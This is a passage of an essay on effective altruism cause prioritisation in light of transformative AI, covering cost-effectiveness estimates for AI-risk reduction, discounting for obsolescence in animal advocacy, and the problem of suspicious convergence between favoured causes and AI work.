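In the first version of the calculation, the reform saves eight times as many lives as bed nets. But a donor willing to spend money on reducing AI risk also has to ask how cheaply others can reduce it.

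NunoSempere explains the point with headphones. A good pair was worth at least $6,000 to NunoSempere in productivity and mental health, but excellent ones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 would have been foolish. A similar confusion of worth with price inflates the value of projects that reduce existential risk. At $5,000 a life, 8 billion lives are worth $40 trillion, so cutting the chance of losing them all by 0.01 percentage points is worth $4 billion. Many speculative projects look cheap beside that. In the invented example, a cut of that size costs $100 million through direct AI work and $500 million through the reform. Both are more cost-effective than the nets, but the reform is a poor way to reduce AI risk because it costs five times as much as direct work.

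Actual prices are far less certain. NunoSempere collects several guesses, including one of $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01 points, based on a gut feeling about the grants available. NunoSempere also models technical AI safety research, estimating that the field has so far removed between 0.01% and 2% of existential risk and dividing this among 300 to 10,000 people. This gives a price of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per 0.01 points. At those prices, $100 million would save between 64,000 and 44 million expected lives, so AI research ranks below the reform on the most pessimistic figure.

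For comparison, the upper quartile of GiveWell's estimate for the Congo grant is about four times the lower quartile. The ranges measure different things, but the gap between a factor of four and a factor of 700 is too large for that alone to explain.

NunoSempere's figure is also an average over everyone who has worked in the field. A donor needs to know the effect of the next $100 million, which may be smaller if earlier donors took the best opportunities. In the invented example, direct AI work would only match the reform if its next $100 million achieved a fifth as much as assumed. That could happen if the new fortunes from AI companies paid for every good safety project available. NunoSempere similarly says that one more billionaire could make the benchmark obsolete.

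Neglectedness, the lack of other people working on a problem, affects the estimate. Work in a neglected field tends to achieve more because the easy things remain undone. According to 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, thousands of people in governments, universities and think tanks already work on war, though few of them understand both geopolitics and advanced AI. Someone who understands both might have a larger effect than another general expert on diplomacy. But a donor who has already estimated the effect of the *next* person or dollar would count neglectedness twice by adding a bonus for it.

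The donor also has to allow for what others would have done anyway, which can matter a lot even where the evidence is good. The Congo grant pays for about 92 million bed nets, but GiveWell credits it with only about 46 million extra ones, because the Global Fund, a large international health funder, would otherwise have bought some nets itself. The grant lets the Global Fund spend that money on delivery instead. GiveWell still isn't sure how the Global Fund and others will react to so large a grant. If bed nets need a correction of this size, a civil-service reform that a government might have carried out anyway surely needs one too.

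Lead time is the delay before the work has any effect on the transition. If the reform takes eight years to change how ministries work, it can help only if important decisions about AI still remain to be made by then. A donor who gives that a 40% chance (an invented figure) should cut the 160,000 to 64,000. Adjusting for the doubt about direction as well reduces the figure to 6,400, less than a third of what the nets achieve. AI research can also have a long lead time if it begins by training students, whereas the nets work within months of each campaign. Whether an effect then lasts requires a separate adjustment.

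### What a good transition is worth

The example values a catastrophe at the 8 billion lives it would end. Many people think extinction is worse than that. *If Now Isn’t the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, Maheshwari's review of *The Precipice*, describes the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population. Parfit argued that the difference between that war and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between that war and peace, because the survivors could rebuild and their descendants could live for a very long time.

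Someone who agrees with Parfit has to use a larger W, which makes the total depend more on the guessed indirect effect. Suppose that extinction is a thousand times worse than the deaths of everyone now alive (an invented figure). The nets' one part in ten million was worth 800 lives and is now worth 800,000, forty times their direct value. If the donor decides that the effect is harmful, because healthier countries will add more to AI development than to AI safety, the programme's total becomes minus 780,000. The donor would then refuse to save 20,000 children because of a guess about one part in ten million. The guessed harm exceeds the direct benefit once extinction is more than 25 times as bad as the present deaths, and philosophers who care about future generations usually have much larger multiples in mind.

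The most serious weakness of the method is that when W is very large, direct value hardly counts and the ranking depends on tiny probabilities that nobody can measure. The sign of an effect matters as much as its size, because if the estimate has the wrong sign, the project ranked best is actually the worst.

The same thing happens in a more careful model. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares carrying on with science as usual against pausing it for a year. Science brings benefits, but it also brings forward a time of peril in which people can make genetically engineered pandemics. Once the model includes a yearly chance *d* that such a pandemic causes extinction, carrying on has an extra penalty:

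*penalty = d × (1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − d)) × V*

V is the expected value of everything that comes after the current era, and 1 − p is the chance in any year that the era ends. (This p is not the probability of a good transition.) The fraction accounts for the chance that people die out before they reach the next era. If *d* is 1 in 10,000 and the era has a 2% chance of ending each year (both figures are invented), the fraction is about 0.995, so the penalty is almost exactly *d* × V. Like the donor's sum, this multiplies a small change in probability by an enormous stake. The ordinary benefits of science can exceed the penalty if V is modest, but a large enough V makes the same science harmful on balance, even with no new evidence about pandemics.

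Counting only present lives avoids much of this trouble. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* gives a practical reason to measure risks in human lives: more people share this value, and hold it more strongly, than most others. AI risk still looks important when measured this way. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) describes a calculation by the economist Charles Jones, who values a life at $10 million, the figure the US government generally uses in setting safety rules. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person. Jones concludes that even a 1% risk from AI would justify spending large enough to matter to the whole economy.

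A reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post about Jones's paper, objected that GiveWell's charities save lives for about $5,000 each, some 2,000 times more cheaply than the benchmark. That is a good objection to a philanthropist using Jones's figure to choose between bed nets and AI safety. But Jones was asking what Americans should be willing to pay for their own safety, and they already pay far more than $5,000 to avoid one death among themselves.

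### Are the numbers worth having?

The obvious objection to these estimates is that people make the probabilities up, and *A critique of The Precipice* raises it against Ord's. An existential catastrophe has never happened, so forecasters have no record of similar cases to learn from and get no feedback on their guesses. The critique adds that there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and warns that people can choose whichever way of assessing a risk supports what they already believe. Its four authors could not agree on whether unreliable numbers are better than none, since a number may give false confidence.

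Ord asked readers not to treat his estimates as precise and said they were meant to show the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes this caveat but adds that people might still anchor on the figures. Even the right order of magnitude may not be enough for the donor, because a factor of ten either way would reverse the reform's ranking relative to the nets. The reform's value fell by that much when the chance of helping went from certainty to 55%.

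The usual reply is that refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the problem. A donor who declines to put a number on the reform and buys $100 million of nets has still ranked the nets first. If the donor wanted to save as many lives as possible, that choice makes sense only if the reform would save fewer than 20,000. A committee that relies on expert judgement also applies an implicit bar for funding, as NunoSempere notes. Written numbers at least let a critic find the assumption that most affects the result.

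This reply shows that the donor can't avoid choosing, but not that invented probabilities improve the choice. A donor may also prefer the nets for a reason the calculation leaves out, such as wanting evidence before spending other people's money. NunoSempere, who has produced many such estimates, admits that anyone who takes them far enough may stop trusting their own results. Grantmakers still use these estimates. In a discussion titled *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a staff member at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, said that it uses cost-effectiveness estimates for AI grants, though its method differs from GiveWell's.

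NunoSempere recommends estimating nearer results instead, such as useful research findings or contact with policymakers, and checking whether a project is clearly better or worse than some alternative. Some of those results can be tested. For example, a training programme could compare applicants it barely accepted with those it barely rejected, and see whether the first group went on to do better work.

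A donor can also work out how large an effect the reform would need to match the nets. If the reform could only help, and a competent government would cut the risk by 2 points, it would have to produce a competent response in one out of every 8,000 AI crises that the government would otherwise have mishandled. With a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of equal harm, it would have to change the outcome in one out of 800. People who know the ministry can debate whether that is likely, which is easier than estimating a change in the seventh decimal place of the probability of extinction.

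## Whether the effects of today's work outlast the transition

A project can improve the AI transition only if its effects last until the transition comes and still do good in the conditions that follow. This is hardly a problem for bed nets, because they work so quickly, but it is one for farmed-animal advocacy. Advocates' best-known tool, the cage-free pledge, does good only while companies keep their promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

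Pledges can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. According to *EA organisation updates thread April 2026* (2026), Aldi Poland has fulfilled a cage-free pledge it made in 2016, but British companies have withdrawn from the Better Chicken Commitment, a similar pledge about chickens raised for meat. Transformative AI would add another way for pledges to fail, because the company that made the pledge or the kind of farm it covers might disappear.

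### Before and after the shift

The charity Anima International wanted to know what AI should mean for animal advocates. Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West answered in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (2025), after two or three days' work. Both think mostly about AI rather than animals, and their conclusions are tentative. They expect little about the world to be the same by 2035, though they allow that AI progress may stall.

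Vaintrob and West divide the future into a "normal(ish)" era, which people can picture by adjusting the present, and a transformed era, in which AI has upended almost everything. A project aimed at the normal era has to pay off soon, while one aimed at the transformed era needs a specific reason to think that its effects will persist and be good. Without such a reason, they count a project's effects after the shift as roughly zero. Someone who thinks McDonald's will honour its cage-free pledge for ten years should therefore count only the suffering averted in those ten years.

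Vaintrob and West think a lasting effect is about as likely to be bad as good, so they reject the reply that enormous stakes make even a small chance of one worth pursuing.

Lewis Bollard, who writes Open Philanthropy's newsletter on farmed animals, replied with six scenarios for 2050. In three of them, the McDonald's pledge is irrelevant because no physical humans remain, people eat quite different food, or they no longer want McDonald's. The pledge might endure in the other three, where society changes radically but people still like McDonald's, AGI turns out to be about as disruptive as the internet, or nobody builds AGI. Bollard didn't think the first three were obviously more likely than the others.

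Two of Bollard's favourable futures contain no radical shift, so they are a reason not to assume that the shift is certain, but they don't count against a rule about what happens after one. The rule is in dispute only in the future where McDonald's survives a transformation, and West doubted that the pledge would survive too. Companies have already used a rise of about 40% in egg prices as an excuse to abandon pledges, and an overturned economy would give them a better one. West also thought that if machines could run the whole restaurant, someone would soon find a more profitable way to produce food than battery cages, and the pledge would then make no difference because nobody would want to use them.

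### What a yearly risk of obsolescence costs

Donors can include the chance that a project becomes obsolete in their estimates as a yearly discount. In an evaluation of Anima International's work in Poland, Šimčikas estimated a 1.5% chance each year until 2049 that something would make a pledge irrelevant, and a 2.5% chance each year for the century after that. Possible causes included human extinction, the collapse of society and cultivated meat (grown from animal cells) taking over the market. At those rates, a pledge has a 69% chance of still mattering after 25 years and less than a 50% chance after about 37.

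Vaintrob and West's alternative schedule, which allows more for AI, lowers the median from 37 years to 9. They call the schedule oversimplified and don't strongly endorse it, but they feel fairly strongly that advocates should apply some discount of this kind, even a simple 10% a year.

Suppose a reform produces a benefit *B* every year and has a 10% chance each year of becoming obsolete. If the first year counts in full, the expected total is

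*B × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = B ÷ 0.1 = 10B.*

The reform is worth at most ten years of its benefit, however long it might last in principle. A delay before the benefit starts reduces the total further.

| Benefit starts | Chance the reform still matters then | Expected total, in years of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 10 |
| In 5 years | 59% | 5.9 |
| In 10 years | 35% | 3.5 |
| In 20 years | 12% | 1.2 |

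Under the 10% discount, a reform that starts in ten years has to do nearly three times as much good each year as one that starts now. Some reforms could do that. In a comment on another post, West agreed that a slow plan can still have the higher expected value after discounting, because quick plans are often more speculative. Vaintrob and West also suggest a cruder rule, under which work that takes more than ten years to pay off counts for nothing. This is much stricter than the discount, which leaves more than a third of a permanent reform's value after the tenth year. The cruder rule makes sense only for someone nearly sure that the world will have changed beyond recognition within ten years.

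The discount also reduces a pledge's value by less than the fall in the median from 37 years to 9 suggests, because the pledge's effect would eventually have ended anyway. Šimčikas's informants guessed that the European Union might ban cages by about 2055, with or without the pledges. If a pledge brings the change forward by thirty years, it is worth about 24 years of benefit at Šimčikas's rates and 9.6 at a constant 10%. Its value therefore falls by a factor of 2.5, compared with a factor of about four for the median. Vaintrob and West don't know how far such discounting would change advocates' priorities.

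For the donor with four proposals, the same 10% annual discount would reduce the value of a net that lasts three years by only about a tenth, while a civil-service reform that needs eight years to take effect would have a 43% chance of still being relevant by then. On its own, the discount favours quick direct benefits over slow ones, whether or not they have anything to do with AI. When a reader asked about short AI timelines, Šimčikas suggested giving to charities that act fast, such as the Shrimp Welfare Project, which works with shrimp farmers on more humane slaughter.

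### Laws, people and moral norms

Some of what people build today might outlast the AI transition, and laws are perhaps the most likely to. Vaintrob and West think that parts of American law are unusually likely to survive. They point to dockworkers whose contracts still pay them after machines took over their jobs, and to the US Department of Agriculture, which is instructed to buy surplus farm products even if no one wants them. A similar rule, perhaps enforced by AI, could keep factory farms running after people had stopped eating their meat. An international agreement that protected "historical practices" might do the same.

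In each of these examples, an arrangement could outlive its purpose, and the lasting effect would be bad for animals. Vaintrob and West therefore think the most promising research is on preventing such lock-ins, meaning decisions that become very hard to reverse. They found no concrete project to fund, though they hadn't looked for long.

There is some statistical evidence that laws last. A commenter on Šimčikas's evaluation cited a study of more than 800 policies that American states had put to close referendums since 1900. Passing a referendum increased a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. The effect persisted through two world wars and the spread of electricity and cars. But human legislatures and courts were in charge throughout, and the commenter wasn't sure the pattern would continue.

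Dickens (2026), in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, sees no obvious way for the politics of 2026 to have any force after AGI. He writes that even if AI systems do what people want, how present law could still apply after AGI is an open problem.

Dickens is just as doubtful about the value of training people. Other advocates had argued that the movement would need skilled campaigners and policy experts when cultivated meat arrived. He answers that AGI would campaign better than any of them and know more about policy. Workshops that teach charity staff to use AI also lose their value as the systems improve. In 2023 people had to learn tricks for wording their requests, but by 2026 they no longer did.

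Vaintrob and West are more hopeful about general skills and adaptable organisations, which they treat as one of the few exceptions to their division between eras. A group with savings and no fixed programme can wait until it understands how AI is changing farms. Harris (2025), in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, also recommends building up reserves, so that an organisation can act at a decisive moment without worrying so much about its funders. This flexibility helps only if human organisations can still affect the situation once it has become clear. Dickens warns advocates to prepare for a time when humans have no control over the future.

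Moral norms might outlast particular laws or organisations. In *What could AI mean for animals?*, an older Open Philanthropy newsletter, Bollard reasons that if humans stay in control of AI, their values will determine how they use it, so the best thing advocates can do may be to keep changing those values. He doubts that AGI would lock in anything, good or bad, while humans remain in charge. On this view, changing attitudes is useful, but the change is less permanent than its supporters might hope.

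A norm also has to affect what people do. The same newsletter observes that the world could already afford to end factory farming many times over and chooses not to. Vaintrob and West note that cruelty-free farms struggle to compete without outside support, so a farmer who cares more about animals may lose business to one who doesn't.

### Teaching AI systems to care about animals

Some advocates try to put the norm into the AI systems themselves. They can ask a developer to mention animals in its "constitution", a document of principles used in training, or write tests and training material that reward concern for animals. Vaintrob and West accept that such methods can influence current systems. The effect might carry over to later systems if developers reuse the document or train those systems on data produced by today's.

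Both routes are fragile. Developers may train future systems by methods that don't use constitutions, or reverse the change because customers dislike it, as someone who asks how to cook veal may dislike a refusal. A long-term commitment from a company, or a regulation, might last longer than a line in one system's constitution. Even values that did persist might count for little if competition removed the AI systems whose concern for animals made them less efficient.

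Animal-friendly values in AI systems could also do harm. If animal farming would otherwise have died out because it was no longer profitable, an AI system that had learned detailed views about how to treat farmed animals might keep farms going in an improved form, leaving the animals worse off than if the farms had closed. Fixed views could also interfere with an AI system that was helping people reason better about morality. And if future animals are part machine, rules written for hens may not suit them. For these reasons, Vaintrob and West prefer general values to specific instructions about hens. They still think animal-friendly values are probably good, but less obviously so than one might expect.

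As with the civil-service reform, doubts about persistence and direction compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that the values have a 20% chance of persisting into the systems that matter and, if they do, a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm. The expected benefit is then 4% of what it would be if the values were certain to persist and help.

Harris is more favourable to this work, but adds the more immediate risk that clumsy advocacy could alienate the AI researchers whose help the movement needs, or produce systems so insistent about animals that the public turns against them.

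### Whether factory farming would survive

Work on farmed animals may be unnecessary if transformative AI ends factory farming anyway. Dickens finds it implausible that transformative AI would arrive and factory farming would persist. In the only two futures he finds plausible, either AI progress slows or superintelligent AI makes the world radically strange, with self-replicating space probes and digital minds. A civilisation that could build such probes could grow meat from cells more cheaply than it could raise animals. Vaintrob and West also expect machines or other technologies to replace farmed animals, as tractors replaced oxen. They think people would keep animals mainly for sentimental reasons, so wild animals would matter more.

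*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* disputes this, assuming that humans as we know them continue to exist. It gives cultivated meat an 80% chance of becoming technically possible and, if it does, a 40% chance of supplying most meat, so the chance that AI ends factory farming is 32%. The blogger it responds to put the second figure at 70%, for a total of 56%. The argument for the lower figure is that AI would make animal meat cheaper too. If a year's supply of animal meat cost a rich person $10 and cultivated meat $10.25, people would choose by taste and habit, and many now want their food to be natural.

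West replied that the people he talks to in AI safety mostly expect a good future in which biological humans survive only as a minor force, like the Amish today. On that view, the appetite for natural meat might survive without mattering much. So the two sides disagree more about who would be eating and making the decisions than about the price of meat. Neither side has much evidence, and a commenter on Dickens's post gave a reason to distrust confident forecasts of either kind, noting that someone in 1965 would have been surprised by a future with powerful computers in every pocket and no human spaceflight beyond the Moon.

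Another reader, James Özden, accepted that the future might be very strange but doubted that this should redirect much funding. He argued that in the strangest futures, today's advocates would probably contribute little to any good that came to animals, so most of their influence would lie in futures where AI came late or changed less. Dickens largely agreed. He said he hadn't meant to argue against ordinary advocacy, and that a person who finds AI too unpredictable can reasonably ignore it. He objected to plans that assume AI will solve the technical problems of cultivated meat but leave its regulators unchanged.

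### Changing plans now

Harris thinks transformative AI could arrive by 2030 and begs animal advocates not to carry on as before, unless they have considered the evidence and disagree, or are unusually well placed to help if it arrives late. He describes several reasonable responses without saying which is best, including helping animals faster, preparing for particular technologies, influencing AI companies, and switching from animal work to AI safety or to the welfare of AI systems that might be able to suffer.

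Harris notes that many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference, so an organisation that wants to work faster can't assume that its usual work is quick enough. Of the options he considers, he is least optimistic about this one. If what matters most is whether people have abolished factory farming by the time transformative AI arrives, a movement that turns entirely to quick improvements may reduce the chance of abolition. He concedes that working faster is the most reasonable choice for someone who expects transformative AI soon and doubts that anyone can foresee or influence what follows.

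*AI does not absolve us of helping animals* argues that animal advocacy should continue. It predicts that governments will sharply restrict AI after some fatal accidents, as many did with nuclear power, and that advocates will still have to persuade people to accept new kinds of meat. Its last argument doesn't depend on those predictions. Even if the only possible outcomes by 2035 were human extinction and free cultivated meat for everyone, ending factory farming a day sooner would still spare animals a day of suffering.

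Harris's example of preparing for a technology is campaigning against a European ban on cultivated meat. If the ban passed, it could last for decades. The campaign would do the most good if AI made cultivated meat cheap and the law still determined whether anyone could buy it. Dickens thinks that future is implausible. Bollard expects political and cultural barriers to outlast the technical ones, and thinks advocates will still need to work on them.

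## Suspicious convergence between a favoured cause and AI

Animal advocates who come to believe that AI will decide the future of farming could change their plans or leave for other work. They could also conclude, more comfortably, that the campaign they already run happens to be what the AI transition needs. Health workers, biosecurity specialists and civil-service reformers can conclude the same about their own fields. Any one of these groups may be right, but they can't all have picked the best way to improve the transition before they had thought about AI.

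Suspicious convergence is the claim that an option already favoured for one reason is also best by a quite different standard. Gregory Lewis described the pattern in an essay about an imaginary opera lover, Oliver, who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she mainly wants to improve human welfare, Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too.

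Eleanor can doubt this without knowing anything about opera, because the best thing for one purpose is seldom the best for another. Oliver's obvious motive for thinking he has found an exception is a separate reason for doubt.

### Why the best on one measure is rarely the best on another

Lewis imagines scoring every option on two measures and plotting the results. If the measures are unrelated, which he calls no convergence, an option's score on one doesn't help predict its score on the other. Under strong convergence, the points lie on a straight line, so the same option comes top on both measures. Most real cases fall somewhere in between, which he calls weak convergence. For example, people who run fast also tend to throw far, but the best sprinter is rarely the best discus thrower.

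Lewis thinks cause areas converge weakly, since what helps the global poor is broadly good for the far future too. The direct value of work in a cause area and its value for the AI transition may be related in the same way. But Hinchcliffe doubts whether healthier populations make AI safer, so it is unclear whether the relationship is even positive.

Specialisation is one reason the winners differ. An athlete who trains only for the discus gives up some speed, and a charity that devotes itself to lowering the cost of a bed net has few resources left for influencing AI policy. But the winners would usually differ even without such trade-offs.

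Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, explains this by imagining a world where wealth depends equally on two unrelated traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence (a standard deviation measures how spread out scores are), around 500 are three above. The ten are probably ordinary in conscientiousness, because there are so few of them. One of the 500 is likely to be very conscientious too, and that person ends up richer than any of the ten.

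### A thousand projects

Suppose that a thousand projects each have a score for direct value, X, and a score for transition value, Y. Both sets of scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and the correlation between them is 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average top score among *n* such projects:

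*top score ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴*

For a thousand projects the answer is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. To predict the same project's score on Y, multiply by the correlation: 0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62. About 5% of projects score above 1.62, so roughly 50 others do better on Y than the project that is best on X. (Lewis describes this halving as the effect of an R-square of 0.5, but the multiplier is the correlation itself, and a correlation of 0.5 is an R-square of only 0.25.)

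How much the donor loses by funding the X winner for the sake of Y depends on how scores translate into good done. If value is the exponential of the score, so that each extra point multiplies it by about 2.7, the best project on Y is typically worth e^(3.24 − 1.62), or about five, times as much as the X winner. If value is ten plus the score, the best project is worth 13.24 and the X winner 11.62, a difference of 14%. The ranking is the same in both cases, with the same 50 projects ahead of the X winner. Donors who believe that the best projects achieve many times more than good ones should therefore expect to lose a lot by this mistake.

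The result depends heavily on the real correlation between direct value and transition value, which nobody knows. For the last column below, value is assumed to be exponential.

| Correlation | X winner's expected score on Y | Others that do better on Y | Value of the best on Y, relative to the X winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | about 260 | 13 times |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | about 50 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | about 2 | 1.4 times |

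### "Also helps", "among the best" and "the best"

The same model shows how much harder some claims about AI are to believe than others. With a thousand projects and a correlation of 0.5, the approximate chances are:

| Claim about transition value | True of the project with the most direct value | True of a project picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Better than average | 97% | 50% |
| In the top 10% | 65% | 10% |
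| In the top 1% | 21% | 1% |
| The best | 4% | 0.1% |

A project that excels in its own field is about forty times as likely as a random project to be the best one for the AI transition. It is still almost certainly not the best, but it very probably does some good for the transition.

The suggestion in Clatterbuck's essay that pandemic surveillance might help in an AI crisis is therefore unsurprising. A surveillance group needs evidence to claim that its existing programme is one of the best ways to prepare for AI, and much more evidence to claim that there is no better way.

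A donor who counts the effect on the AI transition as one benefit among several needs to hear only that a cause helps somewhat. A donor who treats that effect as the main measure of a cause will fund whichever cause ranks highest on it, so people asking that donor for money have the most reason to exaggerate how much their cause helps.

Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, warns against the opposite error of concluding that one trait doesn't matter to another because the best candidate on the first isn't the best on the second. With enough candidates, the two will be different even if the traits have a correlation of 0.9999. Gwern adds that the best all-round candidate will rarely come first on any single trait. In the invented scores for the donor's four proposals, pandemic surveillance had the highest total, though bed nets had more direct value and the laboratory had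 more transition value.

A commenter on Lewis's essay who worked on climate policy concluded instead that it was better to pursue each goal separately. A government might help a poor country build a gas power plant to reduce poverty, and pay Brazil to preserve its forests to protect the climate, rather than look for one project that is best for both. In the thousand-project model, a donor who splits a budget between the two winners gets an average score of 2.43 on each measure. The project with the highest combined score does better, averaging about 2.8 on each. But finding it requires decent estimates of transition value, and a donor without them may do better to fund health and AI safety separately.

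The objection also applies to whole lists of causes. A commenter on Clatterbuck's essay worried that people would ask whether AI had made their work useless, find that it hadn't, and carry on with small adjustments, when they should ask whether they could achieve much more elsewhere. The commenter said it would be "pretty surprising" if the most important causes were nearly the same whether transformative AI was close or far away. Clatterbuck's side agreed that correcting one mistake could encourage the opposite one, and said that working out which causes stay important if AI comes soon would be a good project for the very near future.

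MacAskill's list did change. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* added causes such as AI persuasion, and hardly anyone would have chosen most of them without starting from the AI transition.

### Signs of rationalisation

Motivated reasoning means putting most of one's effort into finding reasons for what one wants to be true. It need not involve a lie or a glaring error. Zhang (2021), in *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism*, quotes a consultant who had assessed the cost-effectiveness of a medical device for the company developing it. Rereading the paper about ten years later, the consultant found that nearly every choice slightly favoured the device. Peer reviewers had missed this because each estimate was reasonable by itself. When ten factors that are each 10% too generous are multiplied together, the result is 2.6 times too high.

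An estimate of a project's effect on AI depends on many choices by the estimator, and there is hardly any data to base them on. Someone who wants the estimate to favour bed nets or civil-service reform could change it greatly without making any choice that a reader would call absurd.

Lewis's examples are people who accepted a new goal and kept their old plans. Some chose a career for ordinary reasons, became effective altruists, and then found that the same career was the best way for them to do good. Others granted that the far future mattered overwhelmingly and concluded that the animal or poverty charities they already supported were still the best choice. Enthusiasts for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, decided that it was a leading altruistic cause. Lewis includes himself, because he had made suspicious arguments for global poverty as a cause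 and was fairly confident that his decision to stay in medicine wasn't really based on the merits.

The easiest sign to notice is a conclusion that stays the same after a large change of belief. If Eleanor becomes convinced that the far future matters most, but keeps the same giving and career and just finds more reasons for them, Lewis thinks she should be suspicious of herself. A health worker could ask what they would have done differently if they had believed five years ago that AI was coming, and the answer is unlikely to be "nothing".

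Another sign is that someone stops searching as soon as they reach the answer they prefer. Lewis describes people who name some benefit that the old cause has for the new goal, then remark that working on the new goal directly is very speculative. In the case of AI, an advocate of global health might say that healthier countries can negotiate more easily, and that nobody knows which safety research will help. Both statements may be true, but the good evidence for health programmes is that they save lives, and their effect on AI negotiations is speculative too. The advocate still has to show that this effect is less speculative than the benefits of safety research, and usually stops before doing so.

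The speaker also tends to leave out rival causes. If the best way to improve the transition is to improve something else first, there are many candidates, including schooling, trade, electricity supply and trust in courts. A health advocate who compares health only with AI research has skipped all of these. Lewis had found just one piece of work that tried the wider comparison for the far future. He also noticed that nearly everyone who thought global poverty was the best indirect route had already been committed to it.

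Even if a cause area survives these checks, the projects within it should change. Health programmes chosen for their effect on AI would probably work in different countries and on different diseases from programmes chosen to save the most lives. If a charity's existing projects also turn out to be the best ones for AI, that is a second coincidence, in addition to the cause area itself suiting both goals.

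Lewis pressed this point when another writer argued that widening people's moral concern to include animals was a leading way to prevent AI-run dystopias. He answered that if AI developers' moral concern was what mattered, a petting zoo at the AI lab DeepMind looked better than a campaign to abolish factory farming. The writer replied that such targeted outreach would seem aggressive and cause a backlash. The writer added that farmed-animal advocacy was neglected and that it resembled the feared future because it concerned vast numbers of suffering beings whom society ignores. The writer did compare the alternatives, but still chose the work they already favoured.

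Some advocates do change their projects. One animal campaigner spent most of a decade staging public spectacles, then came to doubt that they changed public opinion. In 2026 the campaigner argued that news coverage mattered again, because AI systems learn from what people publish. In the same article, the campaigner at first wrote that Claude's concern for animals had improved because of a line about them in the principles Anthropic uses to train it. After more research, the campaigner added a correction withdrawing that explanation.

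Tone can also be informative. A reader of Lewis's essay suggested that anyone who really discovers that opera is best for human welfare should sound amazed.

Zhang proposes checking for motivated reasoning by looking at whether an organisation's mistakes tend to favour its own cause, which doesn't require knowing anyone's motives. Honest mistakes should sometimes favour the cause and sometimes count against it, so if outside reviewers keep finding mistakes that favour it, motivated reasoning is a likely explanation. Zhang found several cases in the effective altruism movement that fit this pattern, but later conceded that the examples suffered from selection bias and couldn't show how common the problem was.

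### When convergence is believable

A biased person can still be right. Lewis warns Eleanor that it would be a fallacy to reject Oliver's arguments just because they came from him, but he thinks she may give Oliver's word less weight. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a group's favourite project really is the best for the transition (these figures are invented). Its supporters would certainly say so if it were true, but also half the time if it were false, so hearing them say it raises the chance only to about 8%. If an outsider with no stake would also certainly say so if it were true, but only one time in fifty if it were false, the outsider's word would raise the chance to about 68%. Any evidence the supporters offer needs separate assessment.

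Some people who appear to be rationalising their support for a cause are arguing for it because their role calls for it. The head of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, wrote that event organisers often asked her to argue that global poverty was the most important cause, though she was deeply uncertain whether it was. She added that people who always argue for one position can end up believing it more than they otherwise would.

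Insiders may also know things that outsiders don't. Someone who has run a disease-surveillance programme may have seen rival governments share data in an emergency and may know which of those arrangements would work in an AI crisis. Lewis suggests separating knowledge from attachment by checking whether insiders predict later changes in expert opinion, or whether their views depend on which cause they encountered first. If people in health and AI each favour the field they started in, at least one group is following its history rather than the evidence.

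Convergence is also less surprising when there are few options. Gwern calculates that with two options and a correlation of 0.5, the same one comes top on both measures two-thirds of the time. For an even chance of this, the correlation has to be about 0.58 with four options, 0.78 with ten and about 0.92 with 190. So the donor with four proposals shouldn't be surprised if one of them is best for both health and AI. But calling it the best of four is a much weaker claim than calling it the best use of $10 million, since the donor could have asked for other proposals.

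Convergence is also easier to believe for a broad category than for a specific option. Lewis questioned the claim, among others, that veganism is best for animals, the environment, health and taste. A commenter objected that veganism covers many diets, and that a different one might be best for each purpose. Lewis accepted part of this, though he still thought it odd that a minority of all possible diets would include the best one for every purpose. Similarly, it is easier to believe that some biosecurity project is excellent for the AI transition than that a particular sewage-testing programme is.

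The most persuasive explanation is a common cause. Another reader defended veganism by pointing out that animals evolved to avoid being eaten, so they spend energy on moving and thinking, which makes them an inefficient way to produce food. This helps to explain why meat uses more land and water, causes more emissions and involves suffering, but not why a vegan diet should taste best. Advocates of good government appeal to a common cause when they argue that competent institutions help with every problem. Supporters of any cause can try to identify a common cause, but they then have to say which of the claimed benefits it explains.

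Lewis's third condition is a wide spread of scores, with a few options far ahead of the rest. This makes convergence more likely only if the extreme scores come from something that both measures share. If one project reached a thousand times as many people as any other, it might well come first on both health and AI. Taking the exponential of every score also puts a few projects far ahead, but it doesn't change which project comes first on each measure.

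A health advocate could also reply that transition value may be so hard to estimate that a good proxy works better. Lewis accepts that this can happen. Suppose a donor's guesses about transition value have a correlation of only 0.1 with true transition value, while well-measured direct value has a correlation of 0.2 with it (both figures are invented). Choosing the top project out of a thousand by direct value would yield an average transition score of 0.65, against 0.32 for choosing by the guesses. Even to help the AI transition, the donor would do better to ignore AI and choose the best health project. But someone would have to show that direct value is the better guide and that no other proxy beats it.

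The donor can't work out what to fund instead from suspicion alone. Lewis notes that the charity with the highest estimate probably isn't actually the best, but it remains the best bet until someone can say which other charity is better.

### The same charge against AI work

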